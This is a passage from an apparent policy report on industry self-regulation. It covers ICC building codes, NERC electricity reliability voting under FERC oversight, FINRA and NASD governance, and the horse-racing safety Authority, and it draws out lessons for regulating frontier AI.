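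The findings also apply only partly to window cords. WCMA is a trade association of the firms it regulates, the type of body Cheit excluded as least promising. UL could refuse to certify a stove and still have other customers, but all of WCMA's members would bear the cost of a stricter standard.

His cases are good evidence that engineers outside government can write strong rules, but much weaker evidence for giving a private body the power to hold off public agencies. OSHA and the FAA could act without NFPA's consent, and the threat that they might was one reason for private bodies to improve.

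### The home builders' four seats

When Cheit was writing, three regional organisations wrote most of the model building codes that American states and cities turned into law. They later merged into the International Code Council (ICC), a private non-profit organisation. Its model codes for houses cover insulation, stairs, smoke alarms and much else. A state or city can adopt them whole, change them or ignore them.

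In October 2019 *The New York Times* revealed that the ICC had for years had a written agreement with the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), the trade association whose members build most new houses. The agreement guaranteed the builders four of the 11 voting seats on each of two committees that review changes to the residential codes.

The four builders cannot block a proposal alone with their four votes out of 11, but they need only two allies to defeat it. Passing a change takes six votes if everyone takes part, so when all four builders oppose it, six of the other seven members must support it.

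Government officials among the ICC's members voted after the committee and could overturn its rejection of a change, but only with two thirds of their votes. Winning in committee therefore gave the builders a second advantage, because just over a third of the officials could then keep the existing text in the code.

Both organisations confirmed that the agreement existed but denied that it gave the builders control, because the builders held a minority of the seats and government officials had the final vote. It is reasonable to have builders on the committees, since they know what a change will cost and whether a crew can carry it out on site. But that does not explain why a single trade association should have a fixed share of the votes, or why the two organisations kept the arrangement private. Several of the bodies Cheit studied had rules against domination by one interest, but outsiders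 can judge whether such a rule works only if they know how members get their seats.

#### Energy rules

The newspaper linked the agreement mainly to the defeat of proposals that would have made houses more energy-efficient or better able to withstand floods and storms. Efficiency gains did slow, according to U.S. Department of Energy estimates. The 2012 edition of the energy code cut the energy use of new houses by roughly a quarter compared with the previous edition. The 2015 edition saved about 1 per cent more, and the 2018 edition about 2 per cent.

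The builders' seats can explain only part of this. If the agreement already applied when the committees considered the 2012 edition, it did not prevent a large improvement in that edition. The cheapest energy savings may also have come first, and officials may have been less willing to vote for more changes after one expensive round. The seats probably made strict proposals harder to pass, but nobody can tell from the energy figures how many would have passed without the seats.

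The officials soon showed that they could override the committees. In late 2019 they voted in unusually large numbers on the next edition and approved many efficiency measures. The 2021 code saved about 9 per cent. Builders and other industry groups challenged the voting, but the ICC left most of the results in place.

In March 2021 the ICC changed its procedure for the energy code. It ended the final vote by government officials and let committees representing different interests settle the text, with a third of the seats reserved for officials. The builders had supported the change, while many cities and environmental groups opposed it. The new procedure still produced a more efficient code in 2024. But after appeals by industry groups, the ICC's board moved several requirements, including wiring for electric appliances and car chargers, into optional appendices.

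#### Fire safety

The clearest test of the builders' power over fire safety came in September 2008, before the newspaper's report, when supporters of fire sprinklers asked ICC members to require them in all new houses. The builders objected that sprinklers were expensive and that smoke alarms already saved most of the people who could be saved. About 73 per cent of the voters backed the requirement, more than the two-thirds needed, and it went into the 2009 residential code.

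The builders then turned to the states, where they had much more success. Most states removed the sprinkler requirement when they adopted the code, and some also barred their cities from imposing one. California and Maryland kept it. The association won these changes through ordinary lobbying of legislators and state code boards. Its four seats at the ICC gave it no vote in either group.

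## Electricity reliability in North America: rules that industry votes on first

American power companies must obey the reliability standards they vote on, whereas states and cities can ignore the model codes that home builders help to write. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit organisation, drafts standards for the high-voltage grid and the power stations connected to it, and puts each draft to a vote by the industry and other interested groups. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then decides whether to make the standard binding, but it is not allowed to write one itself. Google has cited this arrangement as a precedent for regulating AI.

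### FERC's powers under section 215

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a large blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and its standards were voluntary for almost forty years. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and started another blackout, which affected about 50 million people. Congress responded in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. FERC chose NERC as the country's single reliability organisation in 2006, and the first compulsory standards took effect in June 2007.

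Section 215, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 16*, gives FERC these powers:

- It may approve a standard that is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not on how a standard affects competition.
- It must remand a standard that it disapproves of, even in part.
- It may order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter. FERC's own regulations allow it to set a deadline.
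- It may penalise a company directly for breaking a standard.
- It may take "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to make it comply with an order.
- It may propose changes to NERC's internal rules, and NERC cannot change those rules without FERC's approval.

Section 215 lets FERC act against NERC for failing to comply with an order, so *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) understates FERC's powers when it argues that FERC cannot impose consequences on NERC for an inadequate response. But the paper is right about the main weakness. FERC can reject a poor draft as often as it likes, but unlike the American securities regulator, it cannot put a better text into force.

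The law also limits what a reliability standard may cover. Neither NERC nor FERC can order a company to build a power station or a transmission line.

### How the ballot works

A drafting team, made up largely of industry volunteers, posts a draft for at least 45 days of comment, and voting takes place in the last ten days. Voters are divided into ten segments. Six are for businesses that produce, carry or sell electricity, including the organisations that run regional grids. The other four are for large users, small users, government bodies, and the regional organisations that help NERC enforce its standards. A company and its affiliates get one vote in each segment they qualify for, so a utility that owns both power stations and transmission lines can vote more than once.

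NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) sets out the current formula. At least 75 per cent of the people who joined the ballot must respond, and the draft needs two thirds of the weighted vote. If a segment casts *y* votes for the draft and *n* against, its share in favour is *f* = *y* / (*y* + *n*). Abstentions and "no" votes without a comment do not count. A segment with ten or more votes has a weight *w* of 1. A smaller segment has a weight of 0.1 per vote, so six votes give it 0.6. The draft's overall approval is the sum of *w* × *f* across the segments, divided by the sum of the weights.

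NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) includes this imaginary ballot:

| Segment | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 200 | 40 | 0.833 |
| Regional grid operators | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Utilities serving customers | 60 | 35 | 0.632 |
| Utilities dependent on others' lines | 50 | 20 | 0.714 |
| Generators | 7 | 10 | 0.412 |
| Brokers and marketers | 6 | 4 | 0.600 |
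| Large users | 0 | 0 | Not counted |
| Small users | 0 | 0 | Not counted |
| Government bodies | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Regional reliability organisations | 7 | 3 | 0.700 |
| Total | 346 | 116 | 5.491 |

The draft passes with 5.491 out of 8, or 68.6 per cent. If three of the seven generators who supported it switched sides, approval would drop to 66.4 per cent and the draft would fail. It would take 38 transmission owners switching to have the same effect, because each has a much smaller share of its segment's vote. Voters in any small segment have this kind of power, and two of the government voters could also defeat the draft by switching sides.

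The number of segments needed to block a draft depends on turnout. If all ten segments have full weight and three oppose a draft unanimously, it can still get up to 70 per cent, but it fails if average support among the other seven falls below about 95 per cent. If four segments cast only five votes each, the total weight drops from 10 to 8, and three united segments of full weight can block the draft alone, since the rest can supply only 62.5 per cent. NERC has found that four segments have never reached full weight, and both groups of electricity users have chronically few members.

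A draft of NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) forbids any single interest to defeat a proposal. The way votes are counted mostly prevents this, because a single segment, unlike a group on the German nuclear commission, needs some support from other segments to block a draft. But it may not need much, and six of the ten segments represent businesses that sell or carry power.

Voters who are not in the industry have few other ways to affect the text before it reaches FERC. States can form regional bodies under section 215, but these can only advise. One of them, WIRAB, gives the western states' advice to NERC's board (WIRAB, 2026).

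### Overriding a failed ballot

When a ballot fails, the drafting team usually revises the text and tries again, while the old standard stays in force. This became a legal problem when FERC ordered a change, because the voters could stop NERC from obeying. In March 2010 FERC ordered NERC to alter its rules and to comply with an earlier order about a standard on equipment ratings.

NERC responded with Section 321 of its Rules of Procedure, which lets its board of trustees take over if the ballot does not produce a standard that meets a regulator's order. The trustees, who are independent of the companies NERC regulates, can call a technical conference, have a new draft written and, as a last resort, send it to FERC without the voters' approval. In 2023 NERC added Section 322, which lets the board direct work on an urgent standard even if no regulator has ordered one.

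The board did not use Section 321 for more than a decade, then used it twice in 2024, by NERC's count. The first use, in August, concerned solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through electronic inverters. These resources can disconnect during a brief disturbance, just when the grid needs them. According to NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time*, the board acted because of the growing risk and an order from FERC. The draft standard had failed several ballots, and FERC wanted it by 4 November. Voters accepted a revised draft after a technical conference, so the board did not bypass them entirely.

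The second use concerned cold weather, and there the board did send FERC a standard that had failed its ballots.

### Cold weather: a decade of advice

In February 2011 a freeze disabled power stations in Texas and the Southwest. Grid operators cut off customers in turn to prevent a wider collapse, and about 1.3 million were without power at the worst point. In August a joint inquiry by FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect pipes, valves and instruments against freezing, inspect them before each winter and train their staff. Much of this advice was similar to what Texas regulators had recommended after a freeze in 1989.

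NERC turned the advice into voluntary guidance. FERC could have ordered a mandatory standard but did not. Cold weather disabled large amounts of generation again in January 2014 and January 2018. In July 2019, another joint inquiry, into the 2018 event, recommended a mandatory standard, and NERC began to draft one.

It was still working on the draft in February 2021, when a longer and colder storm reached Texas. The state's grid operator cut 20,000 megawatts of demand, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some of them for days. Operators later said the whole Texas grid had come within five minutes of collapse. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, nearly two thirds of them from hypothermia. The count includes some deaths that the blackout did not cause, such as road accidents, but it may have missed many people who died because the cold worsened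 existing illnesses. A BuzzFeed News analysis of excess deaths put the toll at about 700.

The joint inquiry into the storm reported in November 2021 that frozen equipment had caused about 44 per cent of the failures at power stations, and fuel problems, mainly with natural gas, another 31 per cent. Most of the units that froze had failed at temperatures above the minimum their owners said they could withstand. It estimated that protecting four types of component could have reduced the outages in Texas by about two thirds. A NERC standard could have required this protection, but it could not have required gas producers to protect their wells.

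| Date | Step towards a compulsory standard |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | First joint inquiry recommends winter precautions |
| July 2019 | Second joint inquiry recommends a compulsory standard |
| February 2021 | Texas blackout |
| August 2021 | FERC approves the first cold-weather rules, which take effect in April 2023 |
| February 2023 | FERC approves EOP-012-1, on protecting power stations, and orders improvements |
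| February 2024 | FERC approves further rules on emergency operations and planning |
| June 2024 | FERC approves EOP-012-2 and orders another revision by 27 March 2025 |
| January 2025 | NERC announces that its board will override the failed ballot on EOP-012-3 |
| September 2025 | FERC approves EOP-012-3 |

The first compulsory rules took effect more than eleven years after the first joint inquiry's recommendations. They required owners to have a winter plan and train their staff, but did not specify the lowest temperature a plant had to withstand. The 2023 standard did, but it gave existing plants up to five years to comply and let owners exempt themselves for technical, commercial or operational reasons. FERC considered the exemptions too vague and the deadline too distant. It found the exemptions in the next version still unclear.

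FERC nevertheless approved both versions. Rejecting them would have left the weaker 2021 rules in force. The regulator in the bargaining model faces the same choice between a proposed rule and the existing one, but FERC could also approve a standard and order a better one. This let it secure a small improvement immediately and keep pressing for more.

The last revision got 44.54 per cent of the vote, slightly more than in the previous ballot but far below the two thirds it needed, despite a technical conference on FERC's demands. The board then told NERC's Standards Committee to prepare a new draft with help from NERC's staff and other interested parties. NERC (2025) promised to publish this draft for 45 days of comment and hold a special board meeting on it. RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* (2025) reported that the board then voted to send it to FERC without ballot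 approval.

The ballot itself can explain the last part of this delay, but not the years before 2019, when NERC relied on voluntary guidance and FERC did not order it to do more. NERC may have held back from proposing a standard because it expected to lose the vote. If so, this was informal prior consent, and the ballot had more influence than its results suggest. But there were other reasons for restraint. Generators may not recover the cost of protecting plants against rare winter storms, and states could act on their own. Texas did so in 2021, when it passed a law requiring winter protection at power plants.

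### Physical security: a standard in 77 days

Early on 16 April 2013, someone cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, and fired more than 100 rifle rounds into it. The shots disabled 17 large transformers and caused about $15 million of damage. Pacific Gas and Electric, the owner, rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but needed almost a month to repair the site.

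No mandatory NERC standard covered attacks of this kind. The case received little national attention until February 2014, when *The Wall Street Journal* described it in detail and four senators urged FERC to act. On 7 March FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard. NERC shortened its usual comment and voting periods, won the industry's approval and filed the standard on 23 May, 77 days after the order.

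FERC approved the standard, called CIP-014, in November 2014. Owners had to identify substations whose loss could cause widespread failure, have an outside party check their list, assess the threats to each site and write a security plan. The standard did not require any specific protection, such as walls or guards, and it did not cover most of the country's substations.

The vote does not clearly explain the lack of specific protections, because FERC's order had asked for much the same steps and had given owners wide discretion. A 90-day deadline also left little time to work out detailed requirements for very different sites. NERC had limited the standard to sites whose loss could cause "widespread" instability, but FERC ordered it to remove that word because its meaning was unclear.

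In December 2022 gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some for several days. Within two weeks FERC ordered NERC to report on whether CIP-014 was adequate, but this time it did not order a new standard. NERC's staff found that companies were assessing their substations inconsistently and recommended changes to the standard.

The changes went slowly. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) reports four ballots on the revised standard. It received 11.67 per cent approval in July 2024, 47.37 per cent that November and 57.27 per cent in July 2025, then passed the two-thirds mark in May 2026 with 79.21 per cent. The board put the standard on its agenda for 17 June, three and a half years after FERC requested a report.

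The same set of board papers covers two other standards. One extends computer network monitoring to catch intruders who have already got past a utility's outer defences. The other requires companies to report sudden losses of solar and similar generation.

| Standard | FERC order for a standard | First ballot | Last reported ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitoring | June 2025, due by September 2026 | 84.33% | 87.33%, March 2026 |
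| Cold weather, third version | June 2024, due March 2025 | Failed | 44.54%, failed |
| Reporting of generation losses | None | 32.34% | 91.37%, January 2026 |
| Physical security revision | None | 11.67% | 79.21%, May 2026 |

The network standard passed its final ballot less than eight months after its proposal was accepted. The reporting standard took almost three years, although it required little or no new equipment and addressed a problem NERC described in 2020. An order with a deadline clearly helps, but it does not guarantee the voters' consent, as the cold-weather ballot shows. The standards also differ in cost and difficulty, so the table cannot show how much time an order saves. An order's more dependable effect is that Section 321 can be used if the ballot fails.

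### The case for letting the industry vote

As in offshore drilling, most of the experts work for the industry, and NERC can draw on them without hiring them all. NERC also needs standards that work across borders. In Canada, provincial authorities decide whether to adopt them. Nova Scotia's energy board, for example, approves NERC standards before they bind the province's utilities. Canadians might find it harder to accept standards that FERC could rewrite alone.

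When NERC surveyed interested parties in 2025, many wanted to keep both the ballot and the two-thirds threshold. They saw the threshold as protection against poorly supported standards and thought that repeated ballots improved the drafts. The physical-security revision offers some support for this view. After voters questioned which kind of electrical fault companies should assume in their studies, the drafters agreed that the most severe kind was usually the right one, but allowed companies to justify another. Some companies also wanted to reassess their substations every five years, instead of every three, if they had found no critical ones. The drafters kept the three-year interval despite complaints about cost, so the votes delayed this requirement but did not weaken it.

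NERC can also issue warnings while it works on a standard. In April 2026 its board approved an alert listing "essential actions" for connecting data centres and other large computing sites to the grid. Such an alert requires companies to report what they have done, but does not have the force of a standard.

The system's long-term record is respectable. NERC credits it with dealing successfully with "trees, training, and tools", the main problems behind the 2003 blackout. No blackout of that size has happened in North America since the standards became compulsory. Serious failures have still occurred, including one in September 2011 that spread through Arizona, southern California and northern Mexico and cut off power to 2.7 million customers. Better equipment and more careful operators might have reduced blackouts even without compulsory standards.

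Winter performance also shows signs of improvement. In February 2026 NERC's president, Jim Robb, congratulated the industry on performing better during a recent spell of severe cold and ice. But NERC was assessing companies it regulates, and the storm differed from the one in 2021, so the comparison is not a clean test of the new rules.

NERC's own review found faults in the ballot. The ballot's registered membership fell by 15 per cent between 2017 and 2024, and some companies complained they could not keep up with the drafts. Some people voted "no" because they had not read the proposal. A company could cast conflicting votes in different segments, and a vote might not match the company management's position. Several respondents thought large utilities had too much power because they could vote in several segments. A failed ballot therefore does not always show that the industry considered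 a safety rule and rejected it.

The evidence only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The industry voted down a revision that FERC considered necessary to protect the public, which is unusually direct evidence of industry action. But the vote alone does not show that every objection was wrong, or that the voters meant to put their interests above the public's. FERC also got its standard. The earlier, more damaging delay is harder to attribute to the industry, because FERC had the power to order a cold-weather standard and waited.

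### Reforming the process

NERC had already tried to speed up its procedures in 2023. Among other changes, it dropped the final ballot for drafts that had reached 85 per cent approval and met certain other conditions. Its staff found that these changes saved only a little time. Henry, the chief engineer of NERC's regional body for Texas, writes in *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force* that the two failed standards of 2024 made a larger reform more urgent.

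The board set up a task force in February 2025. Ten of its twelve voting members came from utilities, generators and grid operators, and the other two were NERC trustees. A FERC official took part without a vote. In July the group published several options, including having contractors or AI tools produce the first drafts.

Another option was to replace the open ballot with a standing body of two representatives from each of 11 sectors. Each company would have to choose one sector, which would end multiple voting, and the smaller body might vote faster and with more care. But if the two-thirds threshold remained, eight of the 22 representatives could block a standard. Utilities, generators and electricity marketers would hold 14 of the seats, so the industry could still block standards.

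The board accepted the task force's final recommendations on 12 February 2026. NAES, a company that provides services to power stations, describes a ballot body of about 24 members. Mitchell reports in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* that the plan also includes a review of priorities twice a year. A new subcommittee will oversee the writing of standards, and NERC will retire its Standards Committee.

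To carry out the reform, which would restrict the industry's voting, NERC must change its manual for writing standards, and under the existing rules the industry votes on that change too. FERC can break a deadlock over the manual more easily than one over a standard, because section 215 lets it propose changes to NERC's rules itself.

FERC acted on data centres without waiting for the reform. Large computing sites had disconnected suddenly during disturbances, which made the grid less stable. NERC planned to submit its first standards for these sites by the end of 2026. In July, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) made that deadline mandatory, because FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". If the voters reject the draft, the board can use Section 321 again.

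## Stockbrokers and horse racing: private rule-writers a public agency can overrule

FERC can reject NERC's electricity standards but cannot rewrite them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), by contrast, can change the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gained the same power over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority in December 2022. Like NERC, both private bodies are self-regulatory organisations (SROs), which write and enforce binding rules with industry funding and under a public agency's supervision.

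### How FINRA makes a rule

Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public has to join FINRA and obey its rules. These protect savings, not lives, and cover matters such as advertising, record-keeping and the investments a broker may recommend. A rule usually goes through these steps:

1. FINRA's staff write a draft, often with advice from committees of member firms, and sometimes publish it for comment.
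2. The board votes on it.
3. FINRA files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments.
4. The SEC has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings to examine it further. With extensions, it can take up to 240 days. It must approve a rule that is consistent with the securities laws, and if it misses the final deadline the rule counts as approved.

The SEC can also change a FINRA rule already in force. The law allows it to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO it supervises. If FINRA's board refuses to propose a rule the SEC considers necessary, the SEC can add it through its own rulemaking.

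Unlike power companies at NERC, FINRA's member firms don't vote on ordinary rules, but they have a large share of the board. FINRA lists 22 seats: ten for the industry, 11 for the public and one for the chief executive. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), seven of the industry seats represent firms by size, with three for small firms, one for mid-size firms and three for large ones.

Some rules take effect without the SEC examining them first. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists ten actions between 15 October and 23 November 2026, and six concern rules that took effect as soon as FINRA filed them. Most of the six dealt with technical matters such as price limits in overnight trading. Changes to FINRA's fees can also take effect immediately. The SEC can suspend such a rule within 60 days and then decide whether to approve it.

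More contentious rules take longer. In January 2026 FINRA proposed new requirements on brokers' outside jobs and investments. It then amended the proposal, and in May the SEC opened proceedings on whether to approve it (SEC, *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1*, 2026). Amendments like this suggest that FINRA changes its proposals to get them approved, but they don't show who asked for the changes.

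Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses its power to edit SRO rules. In the bargaining model, a strong backstop power would rarely be used, because the SRO offers an acceptable rule to avoid a worse one. But the SEC would also rarely use the power if it found doing so too troublesome, and courts have added to the trouble. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that made stock exchanges refuse to list companies that reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights. The court held that the power to amend exchange rules did not let the SEC regulate how companies govern themselves.

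### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

The SEC could already edit SRO rules when dealers came to dominate the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. NASD regulated dealers and owned Nasdaq, the market where many of them traded. Each dealer posted a price at which it would buy a share and a higher price at which it would sell. The difference, called the spread, was income for the dealer and a cost to investors.

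Dealers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar, or steps of 12.5 cents. In 1994 the finance scholars William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of the quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks in 1991. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $30⅛ or $30⅜. If every dealer keeps to even eighths, the spread cannot be narrower than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would then lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the spread were one eighth. Similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges traded at both odd and even eighths. Christie and Schultz suggested that the Nasdaq dealers might be tacitly colluding.

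Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began to use odd eighths, and the average spread on these shares fell by almost half. Dealers' costs had not fallen that much overnight, so costs alone could not explain the earlier spreads.

Some economists offered a more innocent explanation. Brokers often sent their orders to a favoured dealer who had promised to match the best price on the market. Posting a better price might therefore win a dealer little extra business, which gave dealers less reason to compete on price. This could explain why competition was weak, but not why so many dealers avoided the same four fractions and then changed together.

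In August 1996 the SEC published a report on NASD and settled an enforcement case against it. The report described how dealers pressured and harassed others who narrowed a spread. NASD had failed to enforce its rules against dealers but had energetically pursued traders who annoyed them by exploiting an automated system for small orders. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), the SEC found that dealers had unduly influenced NASD's regulatory work. NASD accepted 14 undertakings, including substantial representation for the public and others outside the industry, and an independent internal audit. It also promised to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

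By then NASD had begun to separate regulation from running the market, on the advice of a committee chaired by former senator Warren Rudman. It finished selling Nasdaq in 2006 and merged the next year with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

As well as relying on a better board, the SEC wrote its own rules in 1996, requiring dealers to display customers' orders that improved on the dealers' quotes. The rules took effect in stages from January 1997, and a later study by Christie, Schultz and others found that spreads on the first shares affected fell by about 30 per cent.

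NASD comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than most of the cases so far. The public interest in competitive prices was clear, investors measurably paid more, and the SEC documented what the dealers did. The Justice Department brought a separate case against 24 firms, which settled without admitting anything, so no court decided whether they had colluded. The dealers benefited mainly from NASD's failure to enforce its rules and did not need a veto over them. No NASD rule required them to avoid odd eighths, so the SEC had no rule text to delete.

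### FINRA's request for an industry majority

Thirty years after the NASD case, FINRA wants to return control of its board to the industry. On 10 November 2026 the SEC gave notice that FINRA had applied to amend its by-laws and certificate of incorporation, with comments due by 4 December. The SEC's list does not describe the new board, but Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, gives the terms, citing the filing and a FINRA fact sheet.

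The new board would have 13 to 20 members. Industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, and the chief executive would have a separate seat. A board of 13 would have seven industry governors and five public ones, so the industry could win a vote even if everyone else opposed it. On a board of 20, with ten industry governors and nine public ones, the industry would hold exactly half the seats. It now holds ten of 22 and needs at least two outside votes for a majority of the full board.

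Industry governors could also form a majority on several committees, including those on nominations and regulatory policy, but the audit committee would keep its public majority. Governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six.

FINRA argues that a smaller board with more industry expertise would work better, and that the main reason for the old safeguards disappeared when NASD gave up Nasdaq. It also points out that its professional staff decide on enforcement and that the SEC still oversees it. The argument about Nasdaq has some force, because FINRA no longer owns a market whose dealers it must discipline. But its rules still cost the firms it regulates money. FINRA has separately asked the SEC to release it from the 1996 undertaking on board membership.

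A public majority does not guarantee independence either. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, complained in its *FINRA Governance Review* that the industry had substantial control of FINRA even though the board had 13 public governors and ten from the industry. PIABA considered five of the 13 too close to financial firms, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA board rife with conflicts of interest, new report finds*. One of the five, then FINRA's chairman, was an executive of the insurer Travelers. PIABA's members earn their living by suing brokers, so they are not neutral, but FINRA's definition of a public governor rules out only people who have a material business relationship with a broker or an SRO. The present chair, Scott Curtis, comes from the industry itself, as chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James. In July, *FINRA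 reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg* (Randall, 2026) reported his re-election.

Some members of Congress want to take FINRA's powers away instead. In April 2025 Representative Lisa McClain introduced the Restoring Accountability in Market Supervision Act, which would transfer FINRA's rulemaking, inspections and enforcement to the SEC. A House subcommittee discussed the bill at a hearing in 2026, but it had made little progress, according to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*. FINRA carries out thousands of inspections a year, funded largely by industry fees. The SEC, which lost hundreds of employees in 2025, would have to find the staff and money to replace it.

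The chief executive of a technology company that serves financial advisers told The Daily Upside that brokers and advisers would prefer the SEC because it has fewer rules. One man's impression is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that an industry's own regulator is more lenient.

In November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades that FINRA and the stock exchanges operate jointly. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC blamed shared ownership by 29 SROs for making the database hard to administer. Its operating cost had grown to nearly $250 million a year.

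### A safety regulator for racehorses

Racing rules affect safety more directly than stockbroking rules do. Thirty horses died at California's Santa Anita racetrack during a season that ended in June 2019. At the time, each state had its own rules on drugs, injuries and track conditions. In December 2020 Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, which recognised a new private Authority to write national rules for thoroughbred racing.

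Five of the nine members of the Authority's board must come from outside the racing industry, and the other four represent groups within it, such as owners, trainers, racetracks and vets. A seven-member committee, with at least four independent members, helps write the rules on racetrack safety, and a similar committee deals with drugs. The industry therefore has neither a veto nor a majority at any stage, and its representatives may disagree. For example, a racetrack may want more horses to run, while a jockey may want a vet to withdraw a lame one.

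The safety rules took effect in July 2022. Vets must inspect horses before a race, and tracks must test their surfaces. The rules also limit jockeys' use of the whip and ban certain horseshoes that raise the risk of injury. Rules on drugs followed in May 2023.

Before these rules could bind anyone, the FTC had to publish them, take comments and decide within 60 days whether to approve them. At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the act and with rules it had already approved, even if it thought another would be better. If it rejected a rule, it could recommend changes, but the Authority decided whether to make them. The FTC could write only temporary rules, and only when it had good cause to act urgently, so the Authority alone could draft lasting ones.

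#### Deaths before and after

The Jockey Club, which registers thoroughbreds, has collected figures on deaths from racing injuries since 2009. After the Authority's rules took effect, it published separate rates for the tracks under those rules.

| Year | Tracks covered | Deaths per 1,000 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | All reporting tracks | 2.00 |
| 2021 | All reporting tracks | 1.39 |
| 2022 | All reporting tracks | 1.25 |
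| 2023 | Under the Authority | 1.23 |
| 2023 | Other tracks | 1.63 |
| 2024 | Under the Authority | 0.90 |
| 2024 | Other tracks | 1.76 |

A start is one horse running in one race, so a rate of 0.90 means nine deaths in 10,000 starts. Between 2023 and 2024 the rate fell by 27 per cent at the Authority's tracks and rose by 8 per cent elsewhere. This is encouraging because a cause common to all American racing, such as better veterinary scanning, should have lowered the rate at both groups of tracks.

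The comparison has several weaknesses. The national rate had already fallen by about 30 per cent between 2009 and 2021, before the Authority had any rules. The other tracks are in places such as Texas and Louisiana, where lawsuits or state opposition kept the Authority out. These tracks may always have had less money and different horses. There are also few of them. If they had 30,000 starts a year, a rate of 1.6 per 1,000 starts would mean 48 deaths, and chance could easily change that number by ten. The table also leaves out deaths in training.

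The rules also did not prevent clusters of deaths at individual tracks. Twelve horses died at Churchill Downs around the time of the 2023 Kentucky Derby, and the racetrack moved the rest of its season elsewhere. The Authority found no single cause. Its rules probably helped, judging by these figures, but two years of separate data are not enough to show by how much.

### What American courts let private groups decide

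Groups of horse owners and trainers sued to stop the Authority, mainly under the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional principle that private parties may not hold final power to regulate others. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in disputes about coal and tobacco.

A 1935 law let coal companies and miners fix hours and wages for the companies' competitors. If the producers of more than two thirds of the nation's coal agreed on maximum hours with the representatives of more than half of the miners, the agreement bound the rest of the industry. Similar agreements could set minimum wages in each district. No public official had to approve either kind of agreement. A company could in theory stay out, but it would lose a refund on a heavy tax. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down the arrangement as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form",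 because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they bound.

Three years later, *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) involved something much closer to a pre-approval right. Congress had authorised the Secretary of Agriculture to require inspection and grading of tobacco at auction markets, but only if two thirds of the growers voting had approved it for that market. Warehouse owners and auctioneers complained that Congress had handed its power to the growers. The court disagreed, because Congress had written the regulation itself and merely made the growers' approval a condition for applying it. The growers could not add to the rules or write different ones.

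The tobacco vote differs from most industry vetoes because the growers stood to gain from honest grading, while the people running the market objected to inspection. But the court's reasoning did not depend on the growers having good motives, and it seems to cover a vote by firms that wanted no inspection.

Congress tried again with coal in 1937. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld the system in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission, which set the prices. Courts have relied on this decision since then to uphold self-regulatory organizations (SROs).

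#### Amtrak and the arbitrator

The passenger railway Amtrak runs most of its trains on tracks that freight companies own. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, a public agency, to agree on standards for punctuality and other aspects of service. If trains were often late, the freight companies could face an investigation and perhaps damages. If Amtrak and the agency could not agree, either could ask for an arbitrator, whose decision would bind both.

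The freight companies sued, and the case lasted more than seven years. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Amtrak, as a private company, could not share the power to regulate. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose, since the government controlled its board and paid many of its bills. In 2016 the appeals court held instead that a company seeking profit, public or private, could not fairly regulate its own rivals.

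In 2018 the same court struck down the law's arbitration provision and left the rest in force. Amtrak could still refuse a standard, but it could no longer impose one without the agency's agreement. British pottery owners had gained most from arbitration because it could take the decision away from a public official, and the American court objected to that feature in the Amtrak case.

### The racing cases, 2022 to 2026

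In November 2022, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the horse owners and trainers. It held the racing act unconstitutional because the FTC could not change the Authority's rules or reject them on policy grounds. The commission in the 1940 coal case could do both.

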